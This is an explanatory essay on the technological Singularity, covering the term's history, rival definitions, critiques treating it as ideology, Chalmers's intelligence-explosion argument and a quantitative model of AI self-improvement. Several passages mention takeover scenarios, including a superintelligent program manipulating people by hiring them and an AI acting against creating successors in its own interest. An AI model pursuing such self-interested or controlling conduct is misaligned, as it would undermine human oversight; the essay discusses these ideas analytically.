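# The technological Singularity: why some critics treat it as ideology and others defend it as a hypothesis

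## What people mean by the Singularity

The technological Singularity is the proposed point at which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast or too strange for human affairs to continue as before. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and popular books brought it to a general audience after 2005. Heads of AI companies now apply the word to the present. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity". Some people treat the Singularity as a forecast that could turn out true or false. Others think we can learn more from it about the people who believe it than about machines. They disagree partly because different writers have used the word for quite different claims.

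### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in a memorial article for John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who developed game theory and did early work on computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence, without mentioning thinking machines or saying when it took place or who chose the word. Just before that sentence, he recalls von Neumann's worry that people might some day lose interest in abstract science.

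"Essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis. Near such a point, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so its behaviour there can't be used to predict a value at the point itself. Ulam was a mathematician writing for mathematicians and probably intended the allusion. On the next page he remarks that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond its original region.

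The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he described a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He welcomed the prospect, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotes.

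Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Danaylov (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, reproduces the page and credits it with the first use of the term in its contemporary technological context.

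Ten years later, Vinge set out the idea at length for a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might arise: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network could "wake up" together with its users, a person could become so closely linked to a computer that the person counts as superhuman, or biologists could improve the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building an artificial one.

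Vinge knew Ulam's sentence and quoted it, but he thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would merely have a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He also took some trouble over the possibility that nothing would happen. If single neurons compute far more than most engineers believed, he reasoned, the computers of the early 1990s might fall short of a brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In that case hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up. In 2007 he gave a whole talk under the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

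Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition, used the word in the title of his bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he calls it "a future period". Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the book's definition, in which change becomes so rapid and deep that it permanently transforms human life, including death. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book predicts that hardware and software will reach human level by 2029. Kurzweil also bet that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough for a judge to take it for a person. He puts the Singularity itself in 2045. On a question-and-answer page for the book, he says that machine intelligence will have access to its own design and will redesign itself faster and faster, until unenhanced people can no longer follow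 technical progress.

The sixteen years between those dates seem odd under Vinge's definition. According to the jacket copy of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s. The Singularity comes only in 2045, when people can connect their brains to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. By that definition, it would have happened perhaps a decade or more earlier. Kurzweil ties 2045 to the moment when the hardware produced is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts finds it unclear why that number should mark a profound disruption when the events he predicts for the early 2030s do not.

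### Three claims under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who belongs to the story himself, complained in 2007 that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". In an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the organisation he founded, he described three schools and gave each of them a modest core claim and a strong one:

- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and a forecaster can work out from them with fair precision when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky puts Kurzweil here.
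- Event horizon: humans have been the cleverest minds on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and technology will shortly produce cleverer ones, so the future will differ from the past in kind. In the strong version nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because you would have to be as clever as the new minds to know what they would do. This is Vinge's school. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a database of old predictions, Vinge described things past that point as "completely unknowable".
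- Intelligence explosion: intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction. The process then runs up to superintelligence, an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, before it meets a physical limit. Yudkowsky names Good and himself.

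The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky points out, but the strong versions contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might predict what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast contradicts the event horizon, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because progress should stop following the old curve once machines do the designing.

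The strong event horizon claim seems the weakest of the three as it stands. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He points out that you would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. But a spectator who can't predict a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will beat an amateur. Similarly, we can know a fair amount about how things will end without knowing what a smarter mind will do.

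A person can hold any one of these views without the other two. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) summarises the position of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who argues for accelerating change. He compares galaxies, living things and aeroplanes by the rate at which energy flows through a given mass, and finds a long acceleration. He expects something beyond sentient beings to emerge, but sees no reason to call that step more important than earlier ones. His account includes no horizon and doesn't depend on a runaway loop.

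The event horizon claim can also stand alone. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a case in which human intelligence stays constant at X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y = a + bt. The machines overtake people at t = (X − a)/b, without any acceleration and without any machine improving another. Sandberg adds that observers might still be surprised if they notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it. Someone who expects this case, and who thinks that people cannot foresee what more intelligent minds would do, accepts the event horizon without needing the other two claims.

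Good's argument is an example of the intelligence explosion. It does not depend on any general acceleration, because it would hold even if the rest of technology advanced slowly. Good also predicted what would come next, which a strict believer in the horizon could not have done. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

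Even an intelligence explosion need not be sudden. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks one is "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff, as reported in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *what are the differences between a singularity*. According to the same thread, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design their successors, can begin gradually, and it amounts to an intelligence explosion only if each round makes the next one faster or larger.

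Sandberg found nine meanings of "Singularity" in the literature, with three main groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. The other meanings include a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined into bodies, and a crisis that comes when a society grows too complex to remain stable. An old FAQ by the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, defines the Singularity as the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Sandberg notes that even Vinge's 1993 paper uses several meanings.

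The last item on Sandberg's list is infinite progress, which hardly anyone believes in. It matters because the word "singularity" can lead people to assume that this is the claim, and then to dismiss the whole subject as physically impossible. Suppose that knowledge X grows according to X′ = gX^φ, where g is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as knowledge accumulates, and X goes to infinity at a definite date. For example, with φ = 2, g = 1 and X = 1 at t = 0, the solution is X = 1/(1 − t), which is undefined at t = 1. Sandberg does not take this to mean that anything real becomes infinite. Such a model may fit growth quite well until some factor that it leaves out takes over.

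### Eden's attempt to tidy the debate

Amnon Eden, who ran a small London think tank called the Sapience Project, edited a volume of essays and rebuttals on the Singularity in 2013. *the technological singularity definition* (2016), published on the volume's website, acknowledges that conflicting accounts have led people to doubt whether the term means anything. Eden tried to remove that doubt in a 2016 report. He concluded that all careful accounts of a Singularity by the middle of this century share three elements, which he wrote as a formula: Singularity = Acceleration + Discontinuity + Superintelligence.

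Acceleration here means a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, economic output or computations per dollar. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history. Eden traces this part of the idea to black holes rather than mathematics. Just as nobody outside a black hole can observe what happens beyond its event horizon, nobody before the Singularity can foresee what comes after it. This analogy fits Vinge's account better than Ulam's. Superintelligence is the newest term in the formula. The 2013 volume's definition omits it because the editors took it to be implied.

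It is hard to judge how far the formula describes what people say and how far it tells them what they ought to say, because that depends largely on which accounts count as careful. Ulam's sentence doesn't mention superintelligence, and Sandberg's straight-line case has no acceleration. When Altman said in July 2026 that the Singularity was here, he described it as part of one exponential curve without a single decisive tipping point, which leaves out the discontinuity. If the Singularity requires all three parts, a critic who refutes one of them has also refuted the Singularity, even though Good's intelligence explosion might still hold. The three separate claims are therefore more useful for judging the arguments.

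Eden also found that writers use "Singularity" for two futures with opposite reputations. In one, AI systems become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, which is closer to Kurzweil's, people merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. Eden complained that newspapers regularly confused the two.

Eden's best-known target is what he calls the "pulp" singularity, meaning film plots such as Skynet sending out killer robots in *Terminator* or the machines of *The Matrix* farming human bodies for electricity. He says this is not a scientific hypothesis. Critics, he argues, often attack these plots and believe they have dealt with the hypothesis, when nearly all serious authors reject the robot uprising and worry about machines that are indifferent to people rather than hostile. His criticism does not extend to popular books, since he lists Kurzweil among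 the writers who made the idea known and draws on him for the account of acceleration.

Eden was not neutral. He wrote the report because he thought phrases such as "rapture of the nerds" were making a legitimate debate look illegitimate, and he wanted policymakers to take it seriously. His complaint about film plots is fair against critics who have only seen the films, but not against those who have read Good, Vinge and Kurzweil carefully and still think the idea's popularity needs explaining more than the idea itself.

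### Two readings

Those who treat the Singularity as a hypothesis see it as a claim about the world that people should judge by argument and evidence. Yudkowsky says a thesis needs premises and conclusions, not just a definition. He dismisses what he calls the "dreaded fourth meaning" of the term, that a lot of crazy nerds expect something huge but unspecified to happen and that this is "geek religion".

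Critics who treat the Singularity as ideology seriously investigate something like that fourth meaning. They think the Singularity is best explained by where the belief in it comes from and what that belief does for those who hold it. They ask who the singularitarians are (people who expect the Singularity and think that others should help bring it about or make it go well), what they hope for, and who gains when the public shares their expectations.

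Criticism of this kind is a branch of futurological criticism. Futurology is the professional and popular practice of describing "the future" from trends and scenarios. A futurological critic studies that practice much as a film critic studies films, and need not offer a forecast. In his 1993 paper, Vinge reports that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations kept ending in something they could not describe. Someone who reads the paper as a hypothesis will ask whether minds cleverer than ours really would be so hard to predict, while a futurological critic will ask how a difficulty that novelists had with their plots came to be presented, at a NASA symposium, as a fact about the next thirty years.

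## What it means to call a prediction ideological

Critics who read the Singularity as ideology need to define the word, because people use it both as a neutral description and as an accusation. The French aristocrat Destutt de Tracy coined "ideology" in a prison cell during the Reign of Terror to name a new science of how people form their ideas. Napoleon turned the word into an insult and, as Eagleton recounts in *Ideology* (1994), called Tracy and his colleagues dreamers and windbags and blamed them for his defeat in Russia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, liberals use the word to criticize partisanship that people don't acknowledge, while conservatives use it to criticize deliberate efforts to reform traditions.

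The philosopher Raymond Geuss separated these uses in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), part of which Eagleton reprints. In the broadest neutral sense, a group's ideology is everything its members believe, plus their attitudes, rituals and art, so every group has one. A narrower sense is the world-view, a set of connected beliefs that members share widely and don't easily give up. These beliefs shape what members do and deal with central matters such as death and work. Many of Kurzweil's followers probably have an ideology in this sense, but so do Quakers and trade unionists, and being part of a world-view is not an objection to a belief.

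In the critical sense, an ideology is a delusion from which people need to be freed. Geuss gives three grounds for calling a belief ideological in this sense: its epistemic faults, its role in supporting power, and its origin. A critic of the Singularity has to show something different for each ground.

### Faults in the belief

Geuss mentions the obvious epistemic question, whether the available evidence supports a belief. But he thinks that the interesting delusions are not simple factual errors, and he describes four other mistakes:

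- People mistake one kind of statement for another, for example a value judgement for a fact. "Machines are the next step in evolution" sounds like biology, but it may also contain a judgement that the step is upward. A critic would have to show that believers rely on the judgement while claiming only to report the fact.
- People mistake the interest of one group for the interest of everyone. Here a critic would have to show that the benefits promised to humanity would go mainly to a few.
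- People mistake a self-fulfilling belief for an ordinary one. Geuss gives the example of people who think the members of some group are lazy, and who treat them in ways that make them lazy. He sees nothing wrong with holding such a belief knowingly. A critic would have to show that believers justify their actions by the forecast without admitting that those actions help to fulfil it.
- People mistake something social for something natural, and regard their own activity as a process outside their control. A critic would have to show that the supposed natural process depends on choices that people could make differently.

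These mistakes only partly affect whether the prediction is true. If people have mistaken a social process for a natural one, the Singularity is not inevitable, but it may still happen if they carry on as they are. A self-fulfilling belief is more likely to come true because people hold it. The Singularity could also arrive when predicted and benefit only a few people. Showing that the evidence is poor is a more direct objection than any of these, and a critic can do that without calling the prediction ideological.

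### Barthes on myth

The French critic Roland Barthes explained how people come to mistake the social for the natural. *Mythologies* (1984), the English edition of a 1957 book, treats myth as a type of speech, by which Barthes means anything that carries a message, including photographs, advertisements and sport. He writes that myth is speech "chosen by history" and cannot grow out of the nature of things.

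Barthes's best-known example is a magazine cover showing a young Black soldier in French uniform, saluting with his eyes raised, probably towards the flag. An ordinary sign joins a signifier, such as a word or picture, to the concept it stands for, in this case a soldier giving a salute. Myth then uses that complete sign as a new signifier, to convey that France is a great empire and that all her sons serve her faithfully whatever their colour. It leaves out the soldier's own life and the history that put him in the uniform, and his salute makes the empire look like a plain fact. Barthes headed a later part of the essay "Myth is depoliticized speech", and Garebian (2022), in *Mythologies by Roland Barthes*, describes myths as making social arrangements seem natural and simpler than they are.

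Dale Carrico, a critic of futurology, has applied Barthes's account to the way people talk about "the future". A chart of computing power per dollar is a simple example. It shows that computing became cheaper, but a speaker can use it to suggest that history is heading somewhere by itself. The chart leaves out the companies that built the factories and the customers who paid for the chips. In *The Technological Singularity*, a master's thesis in English, Stephens (2015) traces how Kurzweil widens the claim from Moore's law to all computing, then to all technology, and finally to biological evolution. The decisions of chip companies become the latest part of a curve that began with the cell, which is the kind of law of history that Karl Popper attacked.

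Barthes's analysis does not make the chart wrong, since the soldier really was saluting and computing really did become cheaper. The analysis can show that someone has left people out of the story, but not that the story will end differently. Stephens does raise one objection to the prediction itself. Kurzweil's turning points lie further apart the further back he goes, which leaves him a good deal of freedom in choosing them. Somebody else could choose the events and check whether the same curve appears. Stephens's larger claim, that the Singularity often works as a projection of late capitalism, is much harder to use as evidence, especially since he also finds that it mirrors classical Marxism.

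### What the belief does

A belief is ideological on the functional ground if it supports or legitimises domination. Geuss points out that a belief can support domination without legitimising it. People who think their rulers are too strong and ruthless to resist will probably not resist them, but they need not think the rulers are in the right. Similarly, the belief that nobody can stop the Singularity could discourage people from regulating AI companies without persuading them that the companies deserve their power. By contrast, the belief that the Singularity will abolish death might persuade people that the companies deserve it.

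A critic has to show both that the belief has such effects and that the power it supports is unjust or unnecessary. Geuss insists on the second point because power can frustrate people's wishes legitimately, as courts and tax offices often do. *Theories of Ideology*, a survey that uses Geuss's three grounds, adds that functionalists usually also claim that ideologies exist because they support unjust social orders. Supporting that claim takes more evidence than finding someone who benefits. Shops that sell plywood benefit from storm warnings, but forecasters don't issue the warnings for that reason.

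A forecast can serve someone's interests and still be true. Geuss asks why a belief with bad effects should count as false, and suggests that its holders are deluded if they would give it up on learning of those effects. His suggestion works better for loyalties and values than for forecasts. A person might abandon a loyalty after learning whom it serves, but learning that plywood sellers profit from a storm forecast is no reason to stop expecting the storm.

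Some theorists of power reject the functional ground entirely. In *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, Roberts (2024) considers the view that ideology serves a system of power by obscuring people's political agency or legitimising the governing class. He calls this view "worthless" and says it has no basis in any realistic analysis of domination.

### Where the belief comes from

The genetic ground for calling a belief ideological is its origin. People may hold a belief because of their class position, or as a collective rationalisation of motives they don't admit to. The standard objection is that this commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of its origin rather than its faults. The chemist August Kekulé said that he found the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but the dream isn't evidence for or against that structure.

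Geuss accepts the objection for scientific statements but thinks whole outlooks may be different. If people hold an outlook only from motives they could not acknowledge, and would see that they had no reason to hold it if they did acknowledge them, then the outlook depends on their ignorance about themselves. Geuss is not sure that such cases exist. To make this charge against a singularitarian, a critic would have to show both a fear of death and that nothing else supports the belief. Someone who admits to the fear can still point to Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

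A more modest use of a belief's origins is to judge how much weight a person's endorsement deserves. Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true. An expert then endorses it, and you think she would do so 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Your estimate should rise to about 31%. Now suppose you learn that her hopes, or her shares in an AI company, would have led her to endorse the claim 80% of the time whether or not it was true. Her endorsement is then no evidence either way, so your estimate should return to 10%.

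But it should not fall below 10%, because exposing a motive can remove the support that testimony gave a claim without providing evidence against the claim. The same reasoning applies to critics whose careers or politics would have led them to reject the Singularity anyway.

### Malthus's population forecast

A critic could call Thomas Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) ideological on all three grounds, but people could still check some of its main claims. Malthus, an English clergyman, wrote it after a conversation with his father about William Godwin, a radical philosopher who expected society to keep improving. Malthus replied that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years, while food can at best increase by the same fixed amount in each period. At those rates, after 225 years there would be 512 times as many people but only ten times as much food,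 though Malthus expected misery and vice to hold the population down long before then.

Malthus presented all this as following from fixed laws of nature. He concluded that poor relief made matters worse, because it encouraged the poor to have children without increasing the food supply. He wanted parish relief abolished, and supporters of the harsh Poor Law of 1834 drew on his argument. Karl Marx objected that each economic system has its own law of population. In Geuss's terms, Malthus had mistaken something social for something natural. A critic could add that the theory suited the people who paid for poor relief, and that Malthus had set out to answer Godwin.

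To find out whether Malthus was right, however, you have to look at populations. His doubling time held up well in the United States, where the population grew from 3.9 million in 1790 to 9.6 million in 1820. Later evidence went against his claim that population always grows when the food supply does. Birth rates in western Europe fell from the late nineteenth century while diets improved, and Japan now has plenty of food and a shrinking population. Marx's objection did identify a weakness in the theory, because the number of children people have depends a great deal on how they live. But it took censuses and birth records to show how far Malthus was wrong and where he was right.

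### Cegłowski's inside and outside arguments

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, used both kinds of criticism in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book, also called *Superintelligence*, argues that an intelligence explosion could destroy humanity. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised the talk approvingly in June.

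Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine that people in robes come to the door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. You talk to them for an hour and can't find a flaw in their argument. If you take the inside view, you judge the argument on its merits, and so you should prepare for the UFO. You could instead take the outside view and conclude from the robes and the remote compound that this is a cult. Cegłowski thinks that people who are easily persuaded should give the outside view a lot of weight, and he counts himself among them. He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies while driving home at night, and would pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

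Cegłowski's inside arguments are mostly about intelligence. He argues that a machine much cleverer than us might not be able to control us, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. A brilliant machine might also lack ambition, like a brilliant roommate of his who did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*. He adds that no surgeon can keep getting better by repeatedly operating on the part of the brain that is good at surgery. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, answers that a program with an internet connection can hire someone to deal with the cat, and that software, unlike a surgeon, can patch itself and restart. These arguments are about machines, so the motives of the people arguing don't matter much.

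The outside arguments concern what believing in superintelligence does to people. MIRI counts eleven and replies to each:

- Grandiosity: believers think the fate of trillions of future beings depends on them. MIRI agrees that we should start out doubting that we live at a pivotal time, but says that such times have occurred, for example when people invented agriculture.
- Megalomania: believers want to take over the world before a machine does. MIRI replies that developers should give the first very capable systems modest goals, because these are easier to get right.
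- Comic-book ethics: believers see themselves as lone heroes. MIRI says it wants many more researchers on the problem and doesn't mind who gets the credit.
- "Transhuman voodoo": belief in superintelligence brings nanotechnology, immortality and the colonisation of the galaxy along with it. MIRI answers that a person can accept one of these beliefs and reject the others. It adds that an accurate forecast at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have sounded extreme too.
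- "Religion 2.0": believers build a God instead of praying to one. MIRI notes that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that you have to look at the arguments and results to tell them apart.
- Simulation fever: believers end up thinking that we live in a computer simulation. MIRI finds that idea deeply questionable and irrelevant to AI safety.
- Data hunger: believers will want to collect everyone's data. MIRI sees no connection between this and the question of whether smarter-than-human AI is possible.
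- String theory for programmers: nobody can test the ideas by experiment. MIRI concedes that this is "a huge problem" and says that researchers should state their ideas precisely enough for others to prove them wrong.
- Rewards for craziness: the wilder an idea, the more credit it earns among enthusiasts. MIRI answers that researchers engage more with Bostrom than with Kurzweil, because Bostrom reasons more carefully.
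- "AI cosplay": believers start to scheme and manipulate as they imagine a superintelligence would. Cegłowski's favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. MIRI doubts that people in AI safety are worse than other programmers. It adds that nobody should set the budget for nuclear security by judging the temperament of the physicist Leó Szilárd.
- Alchemy: we understand minds about as well as seventeenth-century alchemists understood matter. MIRI replies that we may be able to build a machine that solves problems without understanding consciousness.

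Two of these objections are about the prediction itself. If nobody can test it, or if we don't know what a mind is, we have reason to doubt it no matter who makes it.

MIRI also replies that a good argument against a claim should work better when the claim is false than when it is true. You can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but only the second sum leads to a contradiction. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost. According to MIRI, once you have heard a good argument, it matters much less whether the person making it looks like a crank.

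MIRI's reply is right about the limits of mockery, but it makes the outside view look weaker than it is. The Wright brothers are memorable because they succeeded. Someone who had bet against every would-be aviator before them would have won far more than they lost. MIRI says that missing every "first" is acceptable when experiments are cheap, but a fatal flaw when they are not. Its point about arguments also assumes that listeners can judge them, which Cegłowski doubts. People who want a conclusion search hard for arguments in its favour and publish the best ones, so listeners should expect to hear impressive arguments for some false conclusions. MIRI adds that respected researchers take the problem seriously, but four of the ten it lists worked for technology companies that were developing AI. Their views may still have some value, but readers have to allow for those ties.

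Several of the outside arguments would matter even if Bostrom were right. Cegłowski worries that talk of superintelligence distracts people from surveillance and the ways people use AI to exploit one another. He compares this to atomic scientists worrying so much about igniting the atmosphere that they forget they are making nuclear weapons. Geuss's functional ground covers this case, since he notes that a belief can divert attention from social conflicts without being false. MIRI thinks that attention to one danger probably draws attention to related ones. Neither side offers evidence about where the attention goes.

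Idle Words opens with the physicists at Los Alamos who, before the first atomic test in 1945, calculated whether the explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the air. They found a satisfactory margin of safety. An outsider who knew only how often people had wrongly predicted the end of the world would have given the same answer, but setting off the bomb for that reason alone would have been reckless. Cegłowski says the physicists could trust their calculation because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. If he is right that the study of minds has nothing comparable, nobody's inside arguments about superintelligence deserve that kind of confidence, including his own argument about the cat.

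## The argument for an intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. This argument takes up only a few lines of the nearly sixty-page paper. Most of the paper is about how brains represent and recall meaning, because Good thought people would have to understand brains or human thought better before they could design an ultraintelligent machine.

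"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if every machine can build a better one, the improvements might shrink so quickly that the machines never become much more intelligent, or each improvement might take much longer than the last. The argument needs further premises about how large the improvements are and how quickly they come, which later defenders have tried to supply.

### Chalmers's premises

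The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that opponents would have to say which part they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises:

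1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

All three hold only "absent defeaters". By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after", within decades. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, made of parts that obey laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. John Searle and other philosophers have objected that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside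 by defining intelligence by behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He takes the history of failed predictions in AI more seriously. He says that many of them were reasonable at the time, and that their failure should make us more cautious.

The second premise depends on how people first produce AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Biological reproduction is not, because improving the process doesn't produce more intelligent children, and copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent either. Anyone who rejects the premise has to believe that human intelligence is at or near the limit of what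 is possible, or of what humans can build. Chalmers sees little reason to believe either. Companies now build the leading AI systems by machine learning, which makes the premise easier to accept than it was in 2010.

The third premise contains Good's argument, and Chalmers supports it with what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can build a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and that machine can do the same. After 49 such steps, the newest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if a 10% increase allows only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, no machine in the sequence will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the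 original designer.

Chalmers thinks denying this thesis is perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later published 26 commentaries on his paper, and Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the thesis. His own evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, but Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important.

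David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns will stay high over a long series of improvements. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. Both objections are right. The proportionality thesis may be true, but support for it has to come from measurements of how research responds to effort.

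The confusion between intelligence and design ability weakens the rest of the argument less, because Chalmers also gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence. This version requires an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since better programmers can build systems that program even better. It also requires that improving this ability improves others that people care about, such as scientific ability. If programming ability explodes but scientific ability doesn't increase with it, the explosion is rather uninteresting. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and says it is an open question how closely such abilities are correlated.

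### Defeaters

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because his conclusion would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevented a Singularity.

Chalmers distinguishes situational defeaters from motivational ones. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters arise when someone could continue but doesn't want to, or when others intervene. Governments might ban the research, for example, or an AI+ might decide that building a more intelligent successor is against its own interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. He also reports a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, who agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a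 foreign power might then build it first.

With this condition, Chalmers claims only what intelligent systems could and would do if nothing stopped them. He leaves open whether people will stop them, so his conclusion is not a prophecy. Someone can accept every premise and still campaign for a ban on such systems. The charge that believers mistake human choices for a natural process therefore does not apply to Chalmers, although it may be fair against others.

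### How fast the feedback could run

Chalmers is no more specific about speed than "soon after", but economists who study innovation have a model that gives speeds. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI systems can do on a fixed stock of computers, and let R be the cumulative research that has gone into improving it. The model assumes S = R^r. The exponent r, called the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

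Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Twice as good software then means twice as much research per month. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the researchers now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

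| r | First three doublings (months) | Time until software is about 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | about 1,000 years |
| 0.9 | 12, 13, 14 | 14.5 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |

When r is 2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into about 41 months. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows. Doublings speed up when r is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1. This threshold matters a great deal if the process can continue forever, but much less over a limited period. With r at 0.9, software still becomes a thousand times better in under fifteen years. A critic who showed that r was slightly below 1 would refute the runaway process but would not rule out a great deal of progress.

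The model leaves out several things that could slow research down. It treats researchers' work as the only input, when they also need computing power for experiments and data for training. It assumes that AI systems can do every part of the research and that r never changes. It includes no physical limits, which is why S can become infinite.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report their central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only one excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured the amount of research crudely, by counting the people who had published papers in a field. Computing power also grew rapidly in the same years, so some of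 the progress attributed to research may be due to bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low.

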